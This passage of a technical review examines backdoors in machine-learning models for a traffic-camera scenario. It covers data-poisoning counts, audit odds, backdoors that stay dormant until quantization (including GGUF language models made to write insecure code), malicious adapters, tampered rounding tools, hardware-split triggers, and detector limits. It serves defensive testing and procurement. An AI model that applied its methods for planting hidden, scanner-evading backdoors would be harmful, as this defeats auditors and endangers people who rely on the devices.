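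- *AgentRAE* (2026) describes an attack on a model that operates a phone by looking at its screen. Success passed 91% as the number of poisoned examples per trigger rose from 1,000 to 2,000.

A stronger trigger can partly make up for a smaller share. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out the trade-off for a very simple model. If $\pi$ is the share of one class that the attacker poisons, the trigger strength $\alpha$ needed for a given success rate follows

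$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(fixed features)},\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(learned features)}$$

If the share of poisoned data is cut by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong in a model with fixed features, but only about three times as strong in one that learns its features during training, as neural networks usually do.

Seddik and Seddik offer this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant count of poisoned samples, but it can explain only part of the result. Under either formula, an attacker who keeps the same trigger must poison the same share of the data, so the count would have to grow with the dataset. Even with learned features, the trigger would have to be about twice as strong to keep the count fixed while the data grow 20-fold, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs.

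The language-model counts therefore don't carry over directly to a camera's classifier. The smaller models in Hu and colleagues' experiment were harder to backdoor, which suggests that a tiny classifier might need more poisoned data. But image classifiers are usually trained on the same pictures many times, so each poisoned picture has more influence than a document used only once to train a language model.

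The difference between count and share matters less for a dataset the size of NVIDIA's, because 250 of 60,000 pictures is 0.4%, similar to the shares that worked in some of the image experiments. In Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, 200 poisoned images were enough for a simple trigger on one type of sign. A few hundred pictures is a reasonable estimate for a sticker that works on any truck. A backdoor that also requires rain would probably need more.

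### What a random check would find

Suppose a vendor has 10 million training items, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers check 10,000 at random. If $s$ is the number of items they check, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned item is

$$P=1-\left(1-\frac{N}{n}\right)^s\approx 1-e^{-sN/n}$$

The sample contains an average of 0.25 poisoned items, and $P$ is about 22%. The reviewers would have to check about 120,000 items to raise $P$ to 95%.

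They must also recognize a poisoned item when they see it. The last column assumes that they do so half the time.

| Training items | Poisoned | Checked | Chance the sample includes one | Chance the reviewers recognize one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 250 | 10,000 | 22% | 12% |
| 10 million | 250 | 120,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 60,000 | 250 | 600 | 92% | 71% |

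A one-half chance of detection may be too low for a truck labeled "van", which most people checking labels would spot. It is probably too high for some of the documents that Hu and colleagues used. One looked like a routine note about a software fix and mentioned in passing that a certain file path should lead to the attacker's command. A program can scan all 10 million items for gibberish or known malicious commands, but whoever writes it would need to know what to look for in a note like that.

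Attackers can avoid wrong labels, but then they usually need to poison more of the data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two attacks with correct labels succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time when 10% of the target class was poisoned. A random sample would almost certainly include some of the poisoned pictures, but reviewers would have to notice something odd about a picture whose label is correct.

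The last row of the table is encouraging for a vendor with a small dataset, who could even check every picture. At five seconds each, 60,000 pictures would take one person about 83 hours, which is little work compared with collecting them. But this would not reveal poison in the much larger collection used to train the vendor's base model.

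## Does converting a model for the device change what was tested?

The traffic camera runs a quantized copy of the vendor's model, in which rounding has changed nearly every weight. A company that scanned the full-precision model therefore tested different weights from the ones in the camera.

An ordinary backdoor can survive conversion while the scanners stop working on the converted file. A dishonest vendor can also build a backdoor that does nothing in the full-precision model and starts working only after conversion, so scanning the original does not reveal it.

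### How rounding changes a model

The simplest conversion picks a step size $s$ for each layer and moves every weight $w$ to the nearest whole number of steps. For $b$ bits,

$$Q(w)=s\cdot\text{clip}\big(\text{round}(w/s),\,-2^{b-1},\,2^{b-1}-1\big),\qquad s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

where "clip" keeps the result within the range that $b$ bits can store. With 8 bits, that range is −128 to 127. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, the step is 0.01.

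Rounding to the nearest 0.01 turns a weight of 0.0149 into 0.01 and a weight of 0.0151 into 0.02, so the gap between them becomes fifty times as large. Weights of 0.0051 and 0.0149 are much further apart, but both become 0.01. Conversion can therefore make two models identical even if they behaved differently at full precision, or introduce differences between two that behaved alike.

Rounding a model's weights is usually harmless because the errors are small and mostly cancel. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of 100 inputs by its own weight and adds the results. If every input is 1, each weight is rounded to the nearest 0.01, and the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the total typically changes by about 0.03.

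An attacker who chooses the weights can make the rounding errors add up instead. Suppose the neuron pushes the answer towards "van" only when its total exceeds 1.8, and the yellow sticker switches on 100 inputs that each have a weight of 0.0151. At full precision, the total is 1.51, so the sticker doesn't trigger that push. After conversion, each weight is rounded to 0.02, the total is 2.00, and the camera reads the truck as a van. The full-precision model would have passed even if an engineer had tested it with the right sticker on a real truck.

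With 4 bits there are only 16 levels, and the step between them grows to about 0.18 for the same layer. An attacker can then change weights by much more without changing what they round to.

### Ordinary backdoors survive, but scanners may stop working

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether defenses still work on converted models. They trained one classifier on everyday pictures in ten classes and another on German traffic signs. For each, they poisoned 10% of the training pictures with a small white square. They ran five defenses on each model at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, for ten tests at each precision.

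The defenses detected the backdoor in two of the ten tests at full precision and in none at 8 bits, which is the drop from 20% to 0% that the paper highlights. Neural Cleanse, the trigger inversion method, made both detections.

| Model | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday pictures | Full | 90.8% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Everyday pictures | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | No |
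| Everyday pictures | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | No |
| Traffic signs | Full | 96.0% | 99.4% | Yes |
| Traffic signs | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | No |
| Traffic signs | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Yes |

The results clearly show that an ordinary backdoor survives conversion, but they are much weaker evidence about the defenses. Four of the five, including STRIP and a detector based on pruning, had already failed at full precision, so the test could not show whether conversion weakens them. Pandey and Ye attribute these failures to using standard settings without tuning. The test procedure may also have contributed, because the published version gives every defense only clean pictures. Three of the four failed defenses look for poisoned inputs and may have had none to detect.

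Neural Cleanse lost both of its detections after conversion. On the everyday pictures at full precision, the mask for the attacker's class measured 215.6, against a median of 282.1, giving an anomaly index of about 2.9. At 8 bits, the mask size was 27.9 for every class. A working search would be unlikely to find the same size for airplanes, frogs and trucks. The converted model probably gave the search no usable gradients, so it stopped at the same place each time.

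The 4-bit results support this explanation. Pandey and Ye rounded these weights to 4 bits but stored them as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so gradients could still be computed. Neural Cleanse caught the traffic-sign backdoor even though the rounding was much coarser than at 8 bits. It missed the other backdoor, but that model had lost 38 points of accuracy, so nobody would have shipped it.

The 8-bit conversion may also have changed very little of the network. By default, the PyTorch function used for it converts fully connected layers and leaves convolutional layers alone, and the network is almost entirely convolutional. This would explain why neither accuracy nor attack success changed by even 0.1 points.

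An older experiment suggests that the tool failed, not the principle. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), Neural Cleanse flagged four of nine 8-bit models with working backdoors, and the patches it recovered from those four closely resembled the real trigger. On a converted model, STRIP also separated inputs with the trigger from those without it. Four out of nine is a poor detection rate, but Neural Cleanse also missed some of the backdoors at full precision, particularly in the largest network.

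The file format is a more practical obstacle. TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices, saves converted models in a format that doesn't allow gradient calculations. To calculate them, an inspector has to extract the weights, rebuild the network around them and imitate the device's arithmetic. Ma and colleagues point out that no standard tool did this and that each conversion setting may have to be imitated separately.

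### Backdoors that wait for the conversion

The nine models in that experiment had an unusual kind of backdoor that stayed dormant until conversion. Ma and colleagues built it in two stages. They first trained a full-precision model with an ordinary backdoor, using a white square as the trigger and poisoning 1% of the data. Converting the model at that point would have carried the backdoor over into the converted model.

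They then trained the model further on pictures that carried the square and had correct labels, which taught it to ignore the square. During this stage, they kept every weight inside the range that rounds to the same integer. If a weight originally rounded to $k$ steps, its new value $w'$ had to satisfy

$$s\,(k-\tfrac12)<w'<s\,(k+\tfrac12)$$

They also kept the step size $s$ fixed. The full-precision model could then lose its backdoor and still convert to the same integers as the backdoored model. An earlier attempt to train both behaviors at once had been unstable because training for one kept undoing the other.

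The experiments covered three network designs on handwritten digits, everyday pictures and traffic signs. Before conversion, the trigger worked 0.2% to 1.0% of the time, no more than a clean model's mistakes would produce. After conversion with TensorFlow Lite, it worked 98.8% to 100% of the time. With PyTorch Mobile, then still in testing, the trigger's success rate on one model rose from 0.7% to 99.5%. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger stayed close to a clean model's both before and after conversion.

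The user's choices during conversion made little difference. TensorFlow Lite uses a small set of sample pictures to set the range of the signals passing between layers. The backdoor became active whether these pictures came from the model's own task or an unrelated one. When Ma and colleagues reported the attack to Google, the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changing the software's settings could not prevent it, because the cause is rounding itself.

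A source-specific version of the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time after conversion. Neural Cleanse missed it in the converted model too, so scanning that file is necessary but may not be enough.

In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) repeated another 2021 attack, Qu-ANTI-zation, on a classifier that sorts small images into 200 categories. The attack also worked at 4 bits, with a success rate of 99.0%.

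Most of these attacks need more control over training than a labeling contractor has. The attacker has to run the second stage of training and keep each weight within its range, which points to a dishonest vendor or base-model supplier. Yang and colleagues cite an exception, a 2024 attack by Huynh and others that plants a dormant backdoor through data poisoning.

### Newer routes: GGUF files, adapters and rounding tools

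The 2021 attacks relied on simple rounding, where an attacker can calculate exactly how far each weight may move. Many people now run language models from GGUF files. The most popular GGUF formats search for the step size that gives the least error in each small block of weights. Moving one weight can change the step size for the other weights in its block, so an attacker can't calculate the exact limits in practice.

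In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need exact limits on how far each weight can move. They fixed the weights that most influence the step sizes and let each remaining weight move only between its original value and its rounded one. About 80% of the converted weights then stayed the same, which was enough for the attack to work.

In one attack, they modified the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to write insecure code after conversion. At full precision, 99.9% of its code passed a security check, compared with 71.5% for the original Llama, so a buyer comparing the two on security would have chosen the malicious one. After conversion to a common 4-bit format, only 20.0% of the malicious model's code passed.

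Another version mentioned McDonald's in 0.6% of its answers before conversion and 86.9% after. A single malicious model could target nine GGUF formats at once, with weaker results in some. The attack also worked on models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, which are small enough for a phone or a car.

In this scenario, an honest volunteer usually converts the model and shares the result. Repeating the conversion, as Liu and Tsai proposed for checking GGUF files, would produce an identical malicious file. But conversion alone triggers these backdoors, so ordinary tests of the converted model should expose them.

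The attacker may not need to supply the main model. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that fits a large language model to a task without changing its original weights. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained malicious adapters that react to the rounding errors conversion introduces in a clean base model. The attacker doesn't alter the base model or the conversion and doesn't know which settings the user will choose.

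One adapter labeled requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. At full precision, it wrongly labeled requests on the attacker's chosen topic as safe 7.3% of the time, the same rate as an adapter without the attack. With the base model converted to 4 bits, the rate rose to between 47.7% and 94.0%, depending on the conversion method. The attack's success rate fell to about 25% in the worst case for the attacker among the settings that Li and colleagues had kept out of training, and to 12% with an 8-bit method. These drops make the attack less reliable than one aimed at a known conversion, but a vendor that sells to many device makers could accept some failures.

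A tampered conversion tool can plant a backdoor in a clean model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes only the part of the tool that decides whether to round each weight up or down. The tampered tool generates a trigger, calculates which rounding choices would strengthen the model's response to it, and makes those choices where they do little harm to ordinary accuracy. The attack needs only the few hundred sample pictures that users normally provide for conversion.

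At 4 bits, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time on one design trained on everyday pictures, and accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than after a normal conversion. At 8 bits, the attack on the same design succeeded only 35.1% of the time and accuracy dropped by about 3 points, because each rounding choice changes a weight by much less. Other designs were more vulnerable. On a small vision transformer, a design borrowed from language models, the 8-bit attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on all three picture collections.

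A device maker could look for weights that the tool didn't round to the nearest step. However, some legitimate tools also do this deliberately, because it can improve accuracy. A better check is therefore to convert the model again with a trusted copy of the same tool and the same settings.

### Conditions set by the device

Some models change again after installation. A "supernet" is a large network that contains many smaller subnetworks, and the device picks one to suit the time or power available. VillainNet, an attack published in 2025, poisons a supernet so that the backdoor works only in subnetworks the attacker chose. For example, a car might use a small, fast subnetwork on the motorway and a slower, more accurate one in town, and the attacker could make only one of them respond to the sticker.

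Testing only the largest subnetwork, or the one running on the engineer's bench, could miss a backdoor in another. If one subnetwork in 100 had the backdoor, an inspector would need to test about 300 at random for a 95% chance of including an affected one, and the scanner would still have to detect the backdoor. The device maker can greatly reduce the testing by limiting the product to a handful of subnetworks and testing all of them. VillainNet's attacker has to control how the supernet is trained, so the threat again comes more from a vendor than from a labeler.

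HAMLOCK, also from 2025, splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts the model so that a few neurons produce unusually high values when the trigger is present, but the model's answer stays correct. A malicious circuit in the chip monitors those neurons and changes the answer when their values are high. On an engineer's computer, which lacks the circuit, the model would still classify a truck with the sticker as a truck.

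This attack requires access to both the model and the chip's design or manufacture, which most criminals don't have. Still, because such an attack is possible, no test of the model file, at any precision, fully covers the product. Testers also have to compare the finished device's answers with those from the same model on a trusted computer, and this can reveal the attack only if the test includes the trigger.

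### Disturbing the rounding

Dormant backdoors depend on precise rounding, so a defender can try to disrupt that rounding. Ma and colleagues suggested adding small random numbers to the full-precision weights just before conversion. In the sticker example, suppose the random numbers are typically about 0.001 in size. About 46 of the 100 weights at 0.0151 would then fall below 0.015 and round down. The total would be about 1.54 instead of 2.00, so the neuron would not activate.

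The right amount of noise is hard to find. When Ma and colleagues increased it, attack success fell, rose, and fell again. They think it rose because moderate noise undid the extra training that had hidden the backdoor, which brought the original backdoor back even at full precision. Egashira and colleagues found that one language model needed ten times as much noise as another, and that too much made the models noticeably worse. As with pruning, a company that doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to choose the amount.

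Yang and colleagues replace the random noise with a calculated correction called QVec. They convert the model once, measure how far each weight moved, and shift the original weights in the opposite direction before converting again:

$$W'=W-\alpha\,\big(Q(W)-W\big)$$

If a weight is $r$ steps away from its rounded value, the correction moves it to $(1+\alpha)\,r$ steps away. Assuming the step size stays the same, the weight rounds differently only if $(1+\alpha)\,|r|>\tfrac12$. With $\alpha=0.3$, weights more than 0.385 steps from their rounded value round differently, and the others round as before. A weight of 0.0151 moves to about 0.0136 and rounds to 0.01, so the neuron's total falls to 1.00.

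The table gives attack success rates on the 200-class classifier for Qu-ANTI-zation and for an image version of a 2024 attack on language models. EFRAP and LAC are older defenses that adjust the rounding or correct the signals between layers.

| Defense | 2024 attack, 8-bit | 2024 attack, 4-bit | Qu-ANTI-zation, 8-bit | Qu-ANTI-zation, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
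| Random noise | 28.0% | 56.7% | 4.9% | 99.2% |
| EFRAP | 0.3% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| LAC | 0.5% | 1.6% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| QVec | 0.04% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Noise is unreliable, while the other three removed most of the backdoor. QVec was best at 8 bits but reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points across the four tests. Its results may also somewhat overstate its effectiveness in practice, because the published procedure picks $\alpha$ by checking attack success when examples of the attack are available, and a device maker would rarely have any. QVec doesn't address ordinary backdoors or malicious conversion tools.

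### Restoring what the conversion changed

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) takes a different approach for language models. It runs harmless text through the converted model and compares each layer's output with what the full-precision layer would have produced from the same input. It then finds the main directions in which the outputs differ and adds a small correction that restores the full-precision result along those directions. This needs 50 harmless prompts and no knowledge of the attack.

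On four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, the complete correction reduced attack success to below 4% in most tests, and the worst average was 11.3%. It also slightly improved scores on a general knowledge exam, whereas QVec lowered them by 4.9 to 11.4 points in the same experiments. The complete correction increased the average memory needed from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, which would defeat much of the purpose of quantizing. A smaller correction needed only 2.9 gigabytes and was nearly as effective in most cases.

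The defenses differed most clearly against an attack that plants a few enormous weights. Adding a weight of 12.7 to the layer whose largest weight was 1.27 increases the 8-bit step from 0.01 to 0.1. Every weight smaller than 0.05 then rounds to zero, including any that had suppressed the bad behavior. Random noise of about 0.001 has little effect at that step size. Attack success was 68.2% with no defense, 58.7% with noise and 65.6% with QVec. The complete ReQOR correction lowered it to 0.3% and the smaller one to 6.9%.

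Seo and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test an attacker who designs the backdoor to leave little trace on harmless text. ReQOR also uses the full-precision model as its standard, so it assumes that model behaves well. If the vendor's model already has an ordinary backdoor, the correction would help preserve it. The method hasn't been tried on small image classifiers, so a camera company would have to adapt it or use one of the defenses from the previous table.

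### Comparing both versions on the same inputs

A device maker can also look for answers that conversion has changed. Li and colleagues propose running the full-precision and converted versions on the same labeled inputs, sorted into groups such as classes. For each group $c$ with $n_c$ inputs, the company calculates the share that the full-precision model gets right and the converted one gets wrong:

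$$H_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\mathbf{1}[\text{right before conversion and wrong after}]$$

The converted model fails if $H_c$, the share of test examples in group $c$ that the full-precision model classifies correctly and the converted model gets wrong, exceeds a preset limit for any group. In a hypothetical example, the full-precision model recognizes 51 of 60 trucks and the converted one recognizes 45. Conversion might have broken 12 correct answers and fixed six wrong ones, for a net loss of six. $H_c$ would then be 12/60, or 20%, because it doesn't subtract the corrections.

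With 60 inputs per group, this comparison caught the malicious adapters in at least 99% of trials under each of five conversion methods, and wrongly rejected the honest adapters in at most 4% of trials. The limits varied by task, from 12.5% to 50% of a group, so a company would need to measure how much an honest conversion normally changes its own model before setting a limit.

The method suits those adapters because they misclassify a whole category of ordinary inputs, so the company needs labeled examples of that category but doesn't have to find a trigger. If a dormant backdoor needs a trigger such as a yellow sticker, both versions will give the same answers on ordinary trucks, and the comparison won't detect the backdoor.

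The company could improve its chances of finding a backdoor by running trigger inversion on both the original and converted models. If a small patch makes the converted model label every vehicle a "van" but doesn't have that effect on the original, the conversion probably activated a dormant backdoor.

Once the company has found a problem, retraining the converted version can help. Li and colleagues trained their malicious adapters further on up to 256 trusted examples, with the converted base model in place. Average attack success fell from 75–99% to 0–6%, depending on the task. Pruning the adapters' smallest weights barely helped.

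### Which version to test, and who should test it

The device maker should test both versions, because each can contain a backdoor that the other doesn't show. The table compares them with a third version, which the device maker creates by reconverting the vendor's full-precision model with a tool it trusts.

| Attack | What the attacker usually controls | Full-precision model | Converted file | Fresh conversion with a trusted tool |
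|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | Some of the training data | Active | Active | Active |
| Dormant backdoor | Training | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Tampered rounding | The conversion tool | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| VillainNet | Training | Active in chosen subnetworks | Active in chosen subnetworks | Active in chosen subnetworks |
| HAMLOCK | Training and the chip | Inactive | Inactive until it runs on the chip | Inactive until it runs on the chip |

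The company should scan the full-precision model for ordinary backdoors before converting it, because that version is the easiest to scan. The camera will run the converted file, so the company has to approve that file before shipping and then sign it. To scan the converted file, engineers can make a copy with the rounded weights stored as 32-bit numbers, which restores the gradients. The copy won't reproduce every detail of the device's arithmetic, so they should run the final class-by-class accuracy tests on the device itself. On a board as slow as the one in the VECODI experiments, 10,000 test pictures would take a little over three hours.

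The vendor can run all these tests too, and an honest one should, since it may have received a poisoned base model. But the device maker can't rely on the vendor's results alone, because most dormant backdoors require control of training, and the vendor is the party most likely to have it. Likewise, a contractor that converts the model shouldn't be the only one to approve the converted file. If the device maker lacks the skill to run the tests, it can hire a laboratory that had no part in training or conversion.

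If the vendor delivers only a converted file, the company can scan a copy rebuilt from that file but can't compare the file with the full-precision model or repeat the conversion. The contract should therefore require the vendor to supply the full-precision model, the name and version of the conversion tool, and every conversion setting.

The approval applies to only one conversion. If the company later moves from 8 bits to 4 to save memory, updates the conversion tool or switches chips, the camera may behave differently even though the vendor's model hasn't changed. The company has to test the new version before sending it out.

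## Can testing rule out an unknown trigger?

A device maker may test both versions of a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on which inputs the company tried.

### What an acceptance test shows

Suppose a company runs a model on 10,000 inputs picked at random from ordinary use, and the model gets every one right. If the model failed on a share $p$ of such inputs, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. With 95% confidence, the company can rule out any failure rate that would make the result less than 5% likely:

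$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}=0.03\%$$

The model therefore fails on at most about one ordinary input in 3,300. The limit on the failure rate is looser for smaller groups. If the inputs included 300 trucks, the limit for trucks is about 1%. If only 15 of them were in the rain, the limit for trucks in the rain is about 18%.

These limits hold only while the device receives the same mix of inputs as the test. Suppose one vehicle in 100,000 is a truck with a yellow sticker. A model that misreads all of these trucks fails 0.001% of the time, far below the limit. A test of 10,000 random pictures has only about a 10% chance of including one. If an attacker then puts yellow stickers on 50 trucks, the model could misread all 50.

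The company can't try every possible picture either. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, the size researchers often use for German traffic signs, there are about $10^{7398}$ different color pictures.

### Detectors against narrow backdoors

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger instead of depending on it to appear in the test data. The method usually relies on one small change working on every picture, so it fails if the trigger is a sticker that affects only trucks or only vehicles in the rain. The search then finds only a large pattern, much like the ones it finds in clean models.

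*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters, mostly on classifiers like TrojAI's road-sign models. The test set for each type of attack had 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the share of models each scanner judged correctly. The two filters are photo effects that change the whole picture.

| Scanner | Patch on any sign | Patch on one class of sign | Nashville filter | Toaster filter |
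|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| ABS | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| ABS, set up for filters | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| BEAGLE | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing once the patch worked on only one class. ABS, which looks for individual neurons that a backdoor has taken over, did better because it scans each pair of classes, but setting it up for one filter barely helped it detect another. BEAGLE did best, but Cheng and colleagues built its scanners from ten captured inputs for each type of attack, which a device maker would rarely have. They also note that TrojAI told teams the types, sizes and possible positions of the triggers before each of its first nine rounds.

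*FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for class-specific backdoors that needs no pictures. It examines the last few layers of the network, which classify the features that earlier layers have extracted. For each class, it generates an artificial set of features that the model strongly assigns to that class, then checks whether those features also raise the model's score for some other class. These layers are small, so checking every pair of classes is quick. Fu and colleagues report that the detector worked against several kinds of trigger and outperformed some detectors that use clean pictures. It would suit a camera company worried about trucks with stickers, but checking pairs of classes doesn't address a condition like rain, which can occur with any class.

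Ma and colleagues, who designed the backdoor that needs both a trigger and an everyday feature such as rain, tested it against eleven defenses. They ran one of them, Neural Cleanse, 20 times on each of 20 backdoored models. Half the models were trained on traffic signs with rain as the condition, and half on faces with eyeglasses as the condition. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor every time, even though the trigger was a plain white square. The average anomaly index was between 1.55 and 1.72, below the alarm level of 2.

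Other detectors had mixed results. MNTD, which trains a classifier on hundreds of clean and backdoored reference models, misclassified about half the models of each kind. MM-BD caught seven of ten backdoored traffic-sign models but none of the ten in another batch, whose backdoors worked about 90% of the time. SCAn, which inspects the training data and was designed with class-specific backdoors in mind, missed 62% to 90% of the poisoned datasets. At run time, STRIP missed at least 99.5% of the traffic signs that met both conditions.

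Ma and colleagues were testing their own attack, and some of these failures may have causes other than the rain. Qiu and colleagues, who include several members of Ma's group, ran Neural Cleanse on large networks with an ordinary backdoor that worked on any input. For each of four network designs on two datasets, they tested a clean version and a backdoored one, making eight pairs. Neural Cleanse judged both models correctly in one pair, flagged both in two, and passed both in the other five.

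An inspector who suspected that rain was one of the backdoor's conditions could run the search on rainy pictures alone. One small change should then work on all of them, as Neural Cleanse assumes. But the inspector would have to repeat the search for night, snow, glare and every other condition they could think of, and for each class if the backdoor might also be class-specific. *Isolate Trigger* (2025), a more recent detection and removal method, takes these combined conditions into account.

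A deliberate hardware fault, rather than a pattern in the input, can trigger a backdoor. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) studied such backdoors in small networks for embedded devices. Neural Cleanse found an ordinary pixel trigger exactly where the researchers had put it, but it missed the backdoors that depended on a fault deeper in the network and sometimes flagged an unrelated class.

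Better engineering can extend the list of triggers a detector covers, but no detector can work against every attacker without assuming something about the attack, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved this in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They add that detectors can still succeed in specific scenarios.

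### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A backdoor that often fails can still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If a sticker works on 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten. Reese and colleagues note that such a backdoor also takes fewer poisoned examples than a reliable one and may leave fainter traces.

The question-answering models on which TrojAI's detectors lost little accuracy had much weaker backdoors than the official models, so a weak backdoor isn't necessarily hard to detect. Most of these models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on inputs with the trigger, and none scored above 0.6, whereas the official rules required a score above 0.75.

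Detectors could lose much more accuracy on language models. The backdoors in that test weren't necessarily very weak, because the researchers included any model whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. There were only 12 such models, too few for the exact scores to be reliable. But the detectors' perfect scores in the official round came from a test that excluded these models, so a device maker shouldn't expect the same performance on a backdoor that works 80% of the time.

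### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Natural trojans are accidental shortcuts in clean models. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have soccer fields and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn that a soccer field means a school. An army that discovered this could disguise its base as a school by building a soccer field, which would work as a trigger even though nobody poisoned the data.

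TrojAI later called these shortcuts "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody intended them. They appear to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts of most types of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data.

Trigger inversion can cause false alarms because it measures how a small change affects the model's answer, not why the model learned to respond that way. In the first 12 TrojAI rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of the clean models. Many of these models had heavier adversarial training than other clean models or came from one particular dataset, but neither pattern held in every round.

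A team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory then looked for natural triggers directly, by calculating patches that would make clean and backdoored road-sign classifiers misread a sign. After the team excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, the clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. However, none of the remaining patches of a planted trigger's size and position worked more than 80% of the time, while TrojAI's planted triggers almost always worked.

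The team concluded that natural vulnerabilities had not distorted TrojAI's scores, yet the closing chapter of the same report attributes many false positives to them. That explanation is plausible, but TrojAI didn't confirm it. The team had planned to check whether models with stronger natural vulnerabilities cause more false positives, but left that for future work.

The gap in success rates could help an inspector tell a planted trigger from a natural shortcut, since a recovered patch that works 99% of the time looks more like a planted trigger than one that works 50% of the time. But a deliberately weak backdoor would look like a natural shortcut. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) instead proposes learning which features naturally belong to each class and masking them, so that what remains is more likely to be a planted trigger.

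For a device maker, whether a trigger was planted or accidental matters mainly when deciding whom to blame. If a ladder on the roof makes the camera mistake a truck for a van, drivers can exploit that whether a contractor planted the flaw or the training pictures happened to show ladders mostly on vans. In either case, the company should ask for more training pictures of trucks with ladders. A scan that flags an accidental trigger has still found a real fault in the camera, even though nobody planted it.

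### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, for some models, no practical detector, existing or future, can find a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

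Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. A test $D$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|\approx 0$$

"Efficient" means the test's running time stays manageable as the model grows. The definition covers every such test, including ones nobody has invented yet.

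The paper has two main results, which differ in what the tester can see. The black-box result is for a tester who can run the model but not look inside it. It applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to the model, like the one that protects a software update. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, so no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some successful attacks doesn't help anyone create new ones.

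A device maker that holds the weights can inspect them as well as run the model, and the construction is not designed to hide the signature check from that inspection. Someone trying to cheat a toll would also struggle to use the construction, because a printed sticker can't control the exact pixel values that a signature would need.

The white-box result is for a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It covers a simple type of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never adjusts:

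$$h(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the $w_i$. The dishonest trainer draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern, then follows the normal procedure on the normal data. Adding the secret key to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. Spotting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers assume are infeasible. The paper sketches a similar backdoor for another one-layer network, based on a different hard problem, sparse PCA.

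Retraining may not remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient-based training cannot change. The signature backdoor can survive retraining in this form, but it is an open question whether the white-box backdoors can.

The white-box theorem doesn't directly cover a traffic camera's classifier, which has many layers and learns the weights in all of them. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They edited the weights of trained image classifiers and added random noise to hide the changes. They proved that telling an edited model from a clean one with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, provided the noise doesn't change the clean model's answers.

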